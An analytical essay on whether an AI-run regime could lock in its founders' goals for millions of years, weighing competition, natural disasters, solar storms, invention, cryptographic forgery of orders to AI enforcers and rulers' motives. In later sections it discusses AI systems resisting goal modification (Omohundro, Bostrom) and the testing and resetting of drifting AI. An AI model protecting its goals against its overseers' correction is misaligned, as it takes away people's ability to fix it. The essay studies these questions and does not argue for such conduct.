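He lets readers choose their own probabilities. If each factor is 50%, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. To get this bound below 1%, someone would need to put each factor at about 21%, which means being nearly 80% confident at every step that the condition would be met.

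The formula assumes that nothing else could protect a society from competition. Assadi acknowledges that many disadvantageous practices survive today, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which are more dangerous. He suspects that this is temporary. Technology now changes which practices are advantageous too quickly for the others to disappear, but they would have time to disappear if technology stopped changing. Wealth might also fall back to subsistence level once growth ended and populations caught up, leaving people with little to spend on anything except survival.

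Competition might not always change a regime's goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems with very different ultimate goals might be equally good at fighting, trading and research. A regime devoted to one religion could then use the same strategies as its rivals and delay most of its religious projects until it was safe. Competition would select for patience and skill but not for any particular belief. The regime's goals might therefore survive, but only if it could still compete while carrying out the loyalty checks and resets that its less cautious rivals skipped.

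An evolutionary future can also become stable, because competition might lead to practices that nothing could displace. But competition would select those practices, so the founders' goals would survive only if they helped a society compete or at least did not hinder it.

### Threats from beyond Earth

Even a regime that ruled the whole planet could face rivals if some of its subjects escaped into space. Suppose a small group travelled to the nearest star at 1% of the speed of light, which would take about 420 years. If the group's economy started at a millionth the size of the regime's and doubled every ten years, it would catch up with a stagnant regime's in about 200 years. The group's fleet would take another 420 years to reach Earth, arriving little more than a thousand years after the escape.

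A dominant institution might therefore have to stop such escapes, though Finnveden and colleagues think the danger would probably end once the institution had sent out its own settlers and controlled all the resources within reach. But those settlers could themselves become rivals. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a reply to a message sent from one edge to the other would take at least 200,000 years to arrive. No central authority could supervise colonies so far apart or settle their disputes in time.

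Each colony would have to keep the original goals on its own. Finnveden and colleagues think this is possible if every expedition carries an AI system with stable goals. Colonies might still develop different methods, so they could also carry the same rules for settling differences when they met. A regime that wanted only to outlive the Earth could avoid most of these problems by settling a few neighbouring star systems, which messages could reach in only a few years.

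Even complete control at home would not remove the threat of alien civilisations, which might already be more powerful than the regime when it first met them. Each side could keep what it held if defenders had the advantage in space, but otherwise the regime might lose everything. Finnveden and colleagues consider aliens the most likely thing to upset a very long lock-in. They think it more likely than not that, without aliens, a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

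Proponents of the argument expect the first encounter with aliens to be billions of years away, even on assumptions quite favourable to alien life. Hanson expects competition with aliens in roughly a billion years, and argues that a regime on Earth could therefore not last forever. His objection hardly affects the claim about a million years. As a simplification, suppose that the chance of meeting aliens is the same every year and that the average wait is a billion years. The chance of meeting any is then 0.1% within a million years and 63% within a billion, and the chance of avoiding them for a trillion years is practically zero.

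A longer wait would give a regime a better chance of lasting a trillion years, because the expansion of the universe will eventually separate groups of galaxies for good. Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years, nobody will be able to travel beyond a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. If the average wait for aliens were 100 billion years, a regime would have about a 22% chance of reaching that time without meeting any. If it controlled all the galaxies still within reach by then, it would never meet outsiders.

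## Could it survive natural catastrophes over geological time?

A regime with no rivals left would still have to survive natural disasters, including some that no government has ever faced. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and a million years is 200 times as long.

Some of these disasters come slowly. Over the past million years, ice sheets have spread across much of Canada and northern Europe about every 100,000 years and then retreated. Sea level has fallen and risen by more than 100 metres. A regime would have thousands of years to move its sites out of the way of the ice.

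Volcanoes give much less warning. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) estimates that supereruptions, which throw out at least a trillion tonnes of material, occur once every 17,000 years, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years. That is far more often than earlier researchers had thought. The estimate uses a database of eruptions from the last 100,000 years and allows for eruptions missing from it. *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years* (Wolff, Burke and colleagues, 2023) uses sulphate in ice cores to count 75 eruptions of at least 100 billion tonnes in that period.

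The Sun occasionally releases bursts of particles far more intense than any that instruments have measured. These extreme solar particle events leave spikes of radioactive carbon in tree rings. Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin (2026), in *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares*, count seven confirmed cases and two candidates in 15,000 years, and put the average at roughly one every 1,500 years.

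*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists published estimates for asteroids, exploding stars and flood basalts (vast outpourings of lava that researchers have linked to mass extinctions). The last column of the table shows how dangerous each event could be while still leaving a regime that faced no other threat a 50% chance of lasting a million years.

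| Event | Average interval | Expected number in a million years | Highest chance that each one ends the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme solar particle event | 1,500 years | 670 | 1 in 960 |
| Eruption at least a tenth the size of a supereruption | 2,700 years | 375 | 1 in 540 |
| Supereruption | 17,000 years | 59 | 1 in 85 |
| Ice age | 100,000 years | 10 | 1 in 14 |
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years | 2 | 1 in 3 |
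| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years | 0.17 | any |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years | 0.03 | any |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 0.01 | any |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 0.006 | any |

The rarest events are unlikely to end the regime within a million years. Even if each of the last four kinds were certain to end it, the regime would have about an 81% chance of avoiding them all. Over 100 million years, that chance would fall to about 1 in 2 billion. A period that long would also probably include an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, which Finnveden and colleagues describe as the largest of the last 100 million years.

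### Would humanity last a million years?

In *The precipice*, Ord put the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. This covers both human extinction and a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so if the risk stayed the same, humanity's chance of getting through them all would be

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 37%.

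A regime only as hardy as humanity is today would therefore probably not last a million years. It would have to cut the risk to about a tenth of Ord's figure to have a 90% chance of lasting that long, and to about a hundredth to have a 99% chance.

Even this comparison is too favorable to the regime, because a government can fall in a disaster that humanity easily survives. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across all the environments where people live and left the few survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

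Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated the natural risk of human extinction without needing a complete list of hazards. They used the fact that Homo sapiens has survived for at least 200,000 years. By the same survival formula as for regimes, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be one in a million if the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, and 10% if it were 1 in 87,000. They therefore conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the whole genus Homo, which is about 2 million years old, faced the same risk, then the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

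At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000, humanity would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting another million years, while at 1 in 870,000 it would have a 32% chance. Both risks are upper bounds, so the real chance of survival could be much better, but 2 million years of survival is too short a record to prove that it is.

Our long record of survival might also be misleading, because if science takes a long time to develop, only species that happened to survive that long can study their own past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with four models. When science could emerge by chance at any time, their limits on the extinction rate changed by less than a factor of two, because if the risk were high, most of the few species that developed science would have done so early. The bias became severe only when early science was almost impossible, which they found implausible.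 Their limits also fit the extinction rates of other mammals and the survival of Homo erectus for more than 1.7 million years.

This method works only for dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Our ancestors had no power lines or computers, so their survival is no evidence that a society of machines would be safe.

### Why machines might be hardier than people

Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI-run civilisation to be much more robust than humanity is today. Large eruptions and impacts become global disasters mainly because their dust blocks sunlight for years, killing plants and then the animals that eat them. Machines could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy. Nearly all the natural risk in Ord's estimate comes from supereruptions, so machines that could survive a few years without sunlight would avoid most of it.

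Running the AI systems would take a modest amount of fuel. A one-gigawatt nuclear reactor uses about 25 tonnes a year. If each system needs 1,000 watts, roughly what one leading chip uses now, the reactor could run a million of them for five years on 125 tonnes. Robots and factories would need more power, but storing five years of food for 8 billion people would be much harder.

People may also be less vulnerable to eruptions than Ord's figure suggests. If a supereruption occurs every 17,000 years, his figure implies that each has about a 1 in 60 chance of ruining humanity. Toba in Indonesia erupted about 74,000 years ago, in the largest known eruption of the last 100,000 years, yet communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

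A regime could spread its sites around the world so that local damage wouldn't destroy them all, and it might prevent some impacts. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of an asteroid about 160 metres wide by crashing a spacecraft into it. An asteroid 1 km wide would have over 200 times the mass, so deflecting it would take a much harder push or many more years of warning. Even a regime that had given up new technology would have to maintain its telescopes and rockets to guard against an impact of that size, which happens about once in 500,000 years.

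Computer viruses could threaten machines, though biological pandemics would not. Finnveden and colleagues consider whether a computer virus might evolve without anyone designing it, as biological viruses do. Biological viruses evolve through copying errors, but error correction would remove nearly all such errors in computers. AI systems would still diverge as they had different experiences, but frequent resets would limit this, and tests could catch any bug that had started to copy itself.

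### Solar storms

Finnveden and colleagues do not mention solar storms in their section on natural disasters, although such storms threaten electronics more than people. Ancient societies did not notice extreme solar particle events because Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field protected them. In their 2026 review, Vasilyev and colleagues write that such an event today could instantly destroy almost every spacecraft, except perhaps those in low orbits near the equator. In *Radiation doses during extreme solar energetic particle events* (2026), Dalla, Herbst and colleagues estimate that it could kill astronauts in deep space. The particles can also disrupt the electronics that control aircraft.

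On the ground, the greater danger comes from the clouds of magnetised gas that often accompany solar eruptions. When a cloud reaches the Earth, it can drive damaging currents through long power lines. In March 1989 a solar storm cut off electricity across Quebec for about nine hours.

Researchers disagree about how often the Sun produces anything much stronger. Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues (2024), in *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century*, found 2,889 superflares in four years of Kepler space telescope observations of 56,450 stars, equivalent to observing one star for about 220,000 years. They concluded that flares with more than 10³⁴ ergs of energy, about 20 times the energy they give for the solar flare of 1859, occur about once a century on stars like the Sun.

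An earlier study of stars that rotate about as slowly as the Sun gave a rate of one superflare every 6,000 years. Extrapolating from the Sun's own X-ray flares gives one every million years or more. A regime might therefore face anywhere from about one to 10,000 superflares in a million years. The Kepler team argue that the earlier studies left out many of the most Sun-like stars because their rotation is hard to measure. But the team cannot rule out some unknown difference between the flaring stars and the Sun. *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025) argues that even the particle event of AD 774 was less energetic than a superflare, which suggests that the Sun produces far fewer superflares than the Kepler stars.

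A superflare would not necessarily cause an equally extreme particle storm, and there may be a limit to how strong those storms get. The strongest known storm, in 12350 BC, was only 18% stronger than the one in AD 774, and the 2026 review takes this as a likely sign of a limit. Particle traces left in lunar rocks over about a million years are also consistent with a limit.

The Earth's magnetic field becomes much weaker several times in a million years, for a few thousand years at a time. If this happened five times, for 3,000 years each time, about ten extreme particle events would arrive while the field gave little protection.

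Spreading sites around the world would not help much, because a single solar storm can cause failures across the whole planet. A regime could bury its computers, give each site its own power supply and keep spare transformers. These precautions are much simpler than deflecting an asteroid, but they would have to work about 670 times, with less than a 1 in 960 chance of a fatal failure each time.

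### Rebuilding after a disaster

A regime can restore all its data from one surviving copy, but it cannot copy a chip factory this way. Finnveden and colleagues say that a rich enough institution could spread across the Earth all the resources it needs to recover. They do not work out what this would involve for mines, power systems and factories.

A regime that lost its chip factories would have to replace them before its remaining chips wore out. If 10% of the surviving chips failed each year, 35% would be left after ten years, 12% after 20 and 1.5% after 40. Those chips would also have to run the robots that mined ore, repaired power stations and made the extremely precise equipment that chip factories need. If every factory depended on one mine for a particular material, losing that mine could stop them all.

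A complete backup would therefore need a separate supply chain, from mines to finished chips, in each of several regions. The regime could make this easier by designing simpler chips that a small factory could make, although its AI systems would then run more slowly. It could also store sealed spares. A dominant institution could probably afford all this, but it would have to maintain the backups for the thousands of years that might pass between disasters.

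A disaster could also make the regime lose control without destroying its founding AI. Suppose a solar storm disabled most of the regime's AI enforcers for two years, while copies of the founding AI stayed safe underground. The regime would have to restore its enforcers before its opponents could organise, because the population would be largely unhurt and could seize weapons, power stations and chip factories. If the regime could not take them back, it would have ended, even though its goals survived in those copies. A long volcanic winter would give rebels less of an opportunity, because it would weaken people more than machines.

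### The end of life on Earth

The Sun grows about 10% brighter every billion years. Over a million years the change is only about 0.01%, but the brightening will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

As the planet warms, rain removes more carbon dioxide from the air through chemical reactions with rocks. Plants will eventually run out of carbon dioxide or overheat, and most earlier researchers expected this in about a billion years. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) used newer evidence that temperature only weakly affects these reactions, and estimated that land plants could last up to 1.86 billion years. In *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025) added seafloor reactions and random changes in volcanic activity. They found that strong seafloor reactions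 shortened the time by about 300 million years, but still thought it likely that plants would last more than a billion years.

Using a three-dimensional climate model, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) estimated in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* that plants could survive for another 1.35 to 1.87 billion years, depending on how little carbon dioxide and how much heat they can tolerate. The Earth may start to lose its oceans at about the same time, though climate models give different dates.

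Machines could outlast plants, but a regime that wanted to keep ruling people would need to feed them. It could put a sunshade in space, which would have to block about 9% of sunlight after a billion years and 17% after two billion. Haqq-Misra and Wolf also mention proposals to move the Earth farther from the Sun, or to remove material from the Sun to stop it from getting brighter. Otherwise, the Sun will begin to swell into a red giant in about 5 billion years and will probably swallow the Earth.

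To survive without such engineering, the regime would have to reach another star. It would have plenty of time for the journey, but the ship's electronics would have to withstand centuries of cosmic radiation. On arrival, its machines would have to build mines, power stations and chip factories from raw materials, with no help from home. A regime that had stopped all research before anyone could build such a ship would have to resume it or be destroyed along with the Earth.

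A regime might settle only a few neighbouring star systems so that messages could travel between them quickly, but those stars would not necessarily stay close. Neighbouring stars typically drift apart at around 30 kilometres a second, or a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so after a million years they could be 100 light-years apart. To keep its settlements close together for a billion years, the regime would have to move to new neighbouring stars thousands of times or choose stars that orbit each other.

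The same drift will bring some stars closer. In about 1.3 million years, the star Gliese 710 will pass within about 0.2 light-years of the Sun. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light could then reach it in less than 20 years. Gliese 710 will keep shining for tens of billions of years.

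## Can a regime stay fixed while technology keeps changing?

Even a regime that could withstand every eruption and solar storm might fall because of something one of its subjects invented. New weapons can take away a ruling group's military advantage. The Mamluks, a caste of slave soldiers who fought on horseback, had ruled Egypt for more than 250 years when the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. The Mamluks lost partly because the Ottomans had far more guns. Mamluk horsemen had been slow to adopt firearms, which threatened their status and the value of their skills.

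Other inventions change which ideas can spread. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Jared Rubin, who found that European cities with a printing press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Printers might have settled in cities that were already restless, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had set up his press, to separate the effect of printing from other causes.

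New technology also creates cases that a regime's rules don't clearly cover. Since 1791 the American Constitution has protected people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches. In the 1920s, federal agents tapped telephone lines without entering a house or taking any papers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1928 that this was not a search, but abandoned that view in 1967. An AI system enforcing a fixed constitution would have to settle many such cases, and any of its rulings might depart from what the regime's founders wanted.

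Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century in history. He listed six reasons why past emperors and dictators failed to keep things as they were: ageing and death, other changes in the population, governments' limited ability to monitor and control what goes on, natural events, rulers' wish to improve their societies, and competition between societies. He thinks technology could greatly reduce all of these except competition, though he is far from confident.

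The list does not include invention as a separate cause of change. Karnofsky treats technology mainly as a way to remove instability, and he expects technological progress to tail off eventually. But the inventions that let a government watch everyone would arrive alongside others it did not want.

### Waiting for technology to run out

At technological maturity, no major invention would remain to upset a regime. Bostrom defined the term slightly differently in 2013, as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could feasibly achieve. A society at that level could still invent things, as long as they made little difference to what it could do.

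Maturity would help because it limits the number of dangerous inventions. If a regime faces N inventions that could end it, and has a chance p of falling to each, its chance of surviving them all is

(1 − p)^N.

The table shows the largest p that would give the regime even odds of lasting a million years if nothing else threatened it.

| How dangerous inventions arrive | Number in a million years | Highest chance that each ends the regime |
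|---|---|---|
| One every ten years, without end | 100,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 100 in the first ten years, 100 more by year 100, 100 more by year 1,000, and so on | 600 | 1 in 870 |
| 500 in the first century, then none | 500 | 1 in 720 |

Over a million years, a steady slowdown in technological change would help keep a regime stable almost as much as technological maturity would. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects such a slowdown even if maturity is far off, because people will have explored more and more of the possible innovations. He also expects advanced AI to forecast events much better than people can, which would make rulers less likely to lose power by mistake.

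But to reach maturity, the regime would have to survive all the inventions that come before it. MacAskill thinks AI could drive a society through many of them within years or decades. If 500 dangerous inventions arrived in ten years, the regime would face about one a week. His examples of possible dangers include highly persuasive new ideologies and biological weapons that many people could make. The regime might therefore face the most danger when it had the least experience of running a society with AI.

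It would also be hard to know when maturity had arrived. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that scientists had probably established most of the great underlying principles of physics. Others discovered X-rays the next year, radioactivity the year after and the electron in 1897. The physicist David Deutsch doubts that maturity will ever come. He thinks progress is unbounded and will not end in "some sort of completion" (The Marginalian, 2011). A defender of the argument could answer that the ways of shifting power are limited even if knowledge is unbounded. People might go on proving theorems and writing symphonies forever without threatening anyone's army, but only if none of the new theorems had military uses.

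### Staying ahead of every inventor

A dominant institution might be secure even before technology matures. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a technology that favours certain values changes who holds power only if competing groups start out roughly equal. They find it implausible that an invention would help a powerless faction enough to overthrow an already dominant coalition. If the regime were a thousand times stronger than its opponents, an invention would have to multiply their strength more than a thousandfold to overthrow it, and do so before the regime could copy the invention.

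Inventions that powerful are possible. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was more than a thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional bomb of the war. But it took one of the world's richest governments years to build, and no small group could have built it in secret. The regime would mainly have to fear inventions that were both extremely powerful and cheap.

Karnofsky suggests that whoever automates research first, even by a few months, could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress in science and technology. That lead would shrink as technology approached maturity, because the leader would run out of things to discover while everyone else caught up. The regime would then have to rely on its greater size.

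Until then, it would have to keep doing research to stay ahead, so its AI systems would have to keep learning and might drift. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime that never improved its AI would never have to test a system more capable than the testers. Improving the AI would remove this protection, but the regime could make each new system only slightly more capable than its testers, and give several testers extra computing power to check the new system's decisions. The researchers would also be a danger, because they would learn of each discovery before the regime did.

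### Discoveries that nobody can predict

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to doubt that a regime could foresee what it would face. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow. He reasoned that a forecaster who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it. He thought this applied to calculating machines as well as people. If he was right, a regime could not solve the problem by asking an AGI.

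The best reply is that a regime may not need to know what the discoveries will be. Someone who can't guess a chess champion's next move can still predict that the champion will beat a beginner. Popper accepted predictions about what would happen under particular conditions; he was arguing against the belief that laws fix the course of history. The prediction that a dominant institution would defeat any inventor is closer to the chess prediction. But the chess prediction relies on known rules, and a discovery can show that everyone was wrong about how the world works.

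Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, provides a current example. In a joint statement on 5 December, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so these methods were never as secure as their users believed. The two companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Even so, they are moving their own systems to new cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned.

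A regime with AI enforcers would need cryptography to tell real orders from false ones. The usual method is a digital signature. The sender uses a secret key to compute a signature for each message. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but working out the secret key from the public one should be practically impossible. Each enforcer would carry the regime's public key and obey only orders with a valid signature. The regime could sign new versions of its AI systems and rulings on its constitution in the same way.

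If rebels found a quick way to compute the secret key, they could sign an order to stand down, and every robot would obey it. Error correction would not help, because the message would contain no errors. A huge lead in weapons would not help either, because the weapons would obey the rebels. The founding goals would be safer than the daily orders, because their keepers could check them against older copies, which a new order doesn't have.

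Anthropic and OpenAI did not say which algorithms are affected, so the weaknesses may not involve signatures. But AI has already helped researchers attack one signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, which is designed to resist quantum computers and is not yet in practical use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack takes a few hours on a weaker version of HAWK. Anyone can run the code and confirm that it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice.

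Changing algorithms quickly is one defence. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the US National Security Agency's advice to speed up the move to the newer standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that readiness now depends on being able to change algorithms quickly, not on trusting any single one. But changing algorithms would be risky for a regime. Each robot would need a genuine order to switch, and if rebels could already forge signatures, they could order the robots to switch to a key the rebels controlled.

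The regime could instead require several signatures on every order, using schemes based on unrelated mathematics. Suppose each scheme has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and the regime replaces failed schemes at the end of the year. Three schemes would all fail in the same year about once in a million years, and four about once in 100 million. But the regime can replace a failed scheme only if it knows it has failed, and rebels who had broken one would keep that secret while they worked on the others.

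More attacks by loyal researchers could make the cryptographic schemes that survive them more trustworthy. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), hopes for this, provided that AI does not solve all the hard problems that cryptography depends on.

A regime could also authenticate orders without relying on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. In 1981 the computer scientists Mark Wegman and Larry Carter described a method that uses secret keys shared in advance. If the regime uses each key only once, a forger has almost no chance, however good their mathematics. A robot that received 1,000 orders a day, each using 32 bytes of key, would need about 12 terabytes of keys for a million years. The regime would have to deliver the keys securely and guard its own copies, since anyone who stole them could command the robots. Founders could therefore protect themselves against this kind of discovery,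 but only if they suspected in advance that ordinary signatures might fail.

### Stopping research

Popper's argument applies only while knowledge keeps growing. He considered how someone might stop that growth by suppressing or controlling laboratories, journals and conferences, then universities, books and the printing press, and finally speech.

The most extreme halt that Finnveden and colleagues consider would stop all social change as well as new technology. Karnofsky imagines something similar for digital people, who would live in a virtual environment that reset itself whenever any key feature changed. The computers running that environment would still need power and repairs from outside.

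A regime that stopped research too early might be unable to leave Earth once it became uninhabitable, and it could run out of materials long before that. Known deposits contain about 8 million tonnes of recoverable uranium, and the world's reactors use roughly 67,000 tonnes a year. If a regime kept using today's nuclear technology at the present rate, those deposits would last about 120 years. Before halting research, it would need to develop reactors that use much less uranium, or rely on other energy sources, and learn to recycle nearly all other materials. It would therefore have to live through many of the dangerous inventions it wanted to avoid.

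Rulers have managed to hold back single technologies for a long time. The Ottoman sultan did not authorise a Turkish-language press run by Muslims until 1727, more than 270 years after Gutenberg began printing. But a regime that lasted a million years would have to hold back every dangerous technology at once, and for about 3,600 times as long.

Suppose the world has 8 billion people and one in a million of them attempts forbidden research each year. That adds up to 8 billion attempts over a million years. For the regime to have even odds of surviving them all, each attempt must have less than a 1 in 11.5 billion chance of ending it. If the watchers stopped all but 1 in 10,000 attempts, no more than about 1 in 1.2 million of the rest could end the regime.

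The ban would be easiest to enforce where research needs large laboratories or rare materials. Mathematics needs neither, so the regime would have to control what people did with computers and which AI systems they could use. It would also need to keep studying its own defences, because if it banned its experts from looking for flaws in its codes, only rebels would find them. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

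Finnveden and colleagues think purely technological progress is unlikely to make an AI system's goals drift, so a regime might forbid only the philosophical inquiry that could lead its systems to question those goals. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how the regime would recognise the dangerous reasoning. An AI system might find an argument that seemed to show a better way to achieve its goal but really exploited a flaw shared by all the regime's systems. A co-author replied that the regime could be "unreasonably conservative", giving most systems narrow jobs, letting a few work on technology, and allowing none to do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. The co-author added that this seemed like a bad idea.

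The reader also questioned whether the two kinds of progress could be separated, since new technologies often raise philosophical questions, such as how to use them safely. Mechanical ventilators, for example, made it possible to keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Doctors then had to decide whether such a patient was alive, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed a new definition of death.

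Engineers built the ventilator without having to decide whether a patient on one is alive, and evolution produced human intelligence without any philosophy. So technical progress may often be possible without philosophical progress, but a government still has to decide how its rules apply to the results. If its constitution protects the life of every party member, it needs to know whether a member on a ventilator is alive. A regime that banned philosophy but kept inventing things would face more and more questions that it had forbidden anyone to think about.

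### Do static societies always fail?

Deutsch thinks a society that stops learning will eventually fail, because it will meet a problem that its existing ideas cannot solve. He calls such societies static, and P2P Foundation's *Dynamic vs Static Societies* quotes his description of their "relentless struggle to prevent knowledge from growing". *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* (Dargo, 2021) summarises Deutsch's example of Easter Island, whose people supposedly kept carving statues while their situation got worse, until their society collapsed.

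The example is weaker than it once seemed. In 2024, geneticists who sequenced the DNA of 15 earlier islanders reported no sign of the population collapse that many writers placed in the 1600s. The historian Kevin Jon Fernlund, whom the P2P Foundation quotes, argues that resisting new ideas was not irrational before modern science, because people had no way to test whether an idea was true or useful.

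Early humans made similar stone hand axes for more than a million years, which shows that a way of life can change very slowly without dying out. But no single group had to survive all that time. When one band died, others that knew how to make the axes could move onto its land. A world regime would have no such replacements, so one problem it could not solve would be enough to end it.

An AI-run regime would have advantages that no earlier static society had. Deutsch writes in *The evolution of culture*, published by Taking Children Seriously, that people alter ideas as they pass them on, often by accident, so two minds rarely hold exactly the same idea. But AI systems could copy their knowledge exactly. They could also store solutions to far more problems than the people of Easter Island faced, including every natural disaster known from the geological record.

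A regime that halted research could keep a group of AI systems ready to resume it if a problem arose that its stored knowledge couldn't solve. It would have to decide in advance what counted as an emergency, based only on the dangers it already knew about. The group might fail to solve a problem in time if it started too late, but resuming research at every surprise would bring back the steady flow of discoveries that the halt was meant to prevent.

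## Why would rulers choose to fix their present goals?

Even if a regime stored its goals perfectly, automated its army and halted research, its rulers could still decide to pursue something else. For the regime to last, someone powerful must want its goals to stay the same, which is different from wanting to stay in power. José Eduardo dos Santos, for example, became president of Angola in 1979 as leader of a Marxist-Leninist party and stayed in office until 2017, although the party dropped Marxism-Leninism in 1990.

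A lawgiver can instead fix the rules and give up power. Herodotus writes that the Athenians swore to keep Solon's laws for ten years, and that Solon then went abroad for ten years so that nobody could make him repeal them.

People can also try to stop themselves from changing their minds. The philosopher John Danaher gives the example, in an article for the technology-ethics institute IEET, of smokers who set up incentives and constraints to keep their future selves from smoking again.

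A ruler has three separate choices: whether to stay in power, whether to stop others from changing the rules, and whether to stop himself from changing his mind. A lasting regime has to stop others from changing the rules, but its ruler has to stop himself from changing his mind only if he will live for a very long time and keep the power to change the regime's goals.

A dictator could bind others without binding himself. He could keep the right to change his AI systems' instructions during his life and order them to accept no changes after his death. A will works similarly, because its maker can rewrite it as often as he likes, but the last version becomes final when he dies. Other people have also wanted to shape the future in this way. English landowners so often tried to control their estates for generations after their deaths that the courts developed a rule against it, beginning in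 1682.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to protect it

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates this with an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it had wanted. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explains more generally that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. This applies only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. It can freely change its plans for achieving them.

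The same reasoning could appeal to a dictator who wants one religion to stay supreme. If he let critics of that religion argue with him and they converted him, he might be glad afterwards, but by his present standards his conversion would be a disaster. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) makes the same point about an AI system whose goal is to make paperclips. If someone suggests that it should preserve ecosystems instead, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to.

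MacAskill adds a defensive motive in his Forethought essay. People who value liberal democracy might think it reckless to leave open the chance of a future fascist takeover, and fascists might feel the same about democracy.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that it does not. They reason that an agent is irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, but an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would have some bias towards keeping them. This dispute matters less than it seems for predicting what rulers will do, because a dictator who cares today about the religion of the next century has a motive to prevent his own conversion,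 even if converting would not be irrational.

A bigger problem is that rulers want many things at once. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. The dictator might also want to be admired, to provide for his children and to enjoy making decisions. A constitution that nobody could change would protect his religion but might frustrate these other wishes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that agents will pursue a useful goal from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to catastrophic lengths.

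*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) lists the messiness of human motivation among the theory's possible weaknesses. Bostrom himself observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, knowing they will come to love it for its own sake.

Agents may also change their goals to satisfy others. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a system facing destruction would accept new goals that preserved some of its old ones. Henry of Navarre similarly became a Catholic in 1593 to secure the French throne. A ruler still fighting for supremacy might have to make such a bargain, but a dominant ruler would rarely face anyone who could demand it.

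### What long life, wealth and rapid change would add

Past rulers wanted permanence but lacked the means to achieve it. Finnveden and colleagues mention the pharaoh Akhenaten, who suppressed the worship of gods other than Aten and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, the old religion returned and many of the monuments were demolished. The first emperor of China sent expeditions to find an elixir of immortality and decreed that his successors should number themselves to the ten-thousandth generation, but his dynasty fell after 15 years.

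MacAskill uses religious and political purges as evidence that rulers will try to entrench their views. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants, and her half-sister Elizabeth I later executed Catholics. These purges are good evidence that rulers want to control what others believe, but they do not show that rulers want to restrict themselves.

A longer life would make security more valuable even to a selfish ruler who did not care about the world after his death. Suppose a security system would cut his yearly risk of overthrow from 2% to 1%. If he also had a 5% chance of dying each year, the system would add about 2.4 years to his expected time in power. If he never aged and had only a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a fatal accident, it would add about 49 years.

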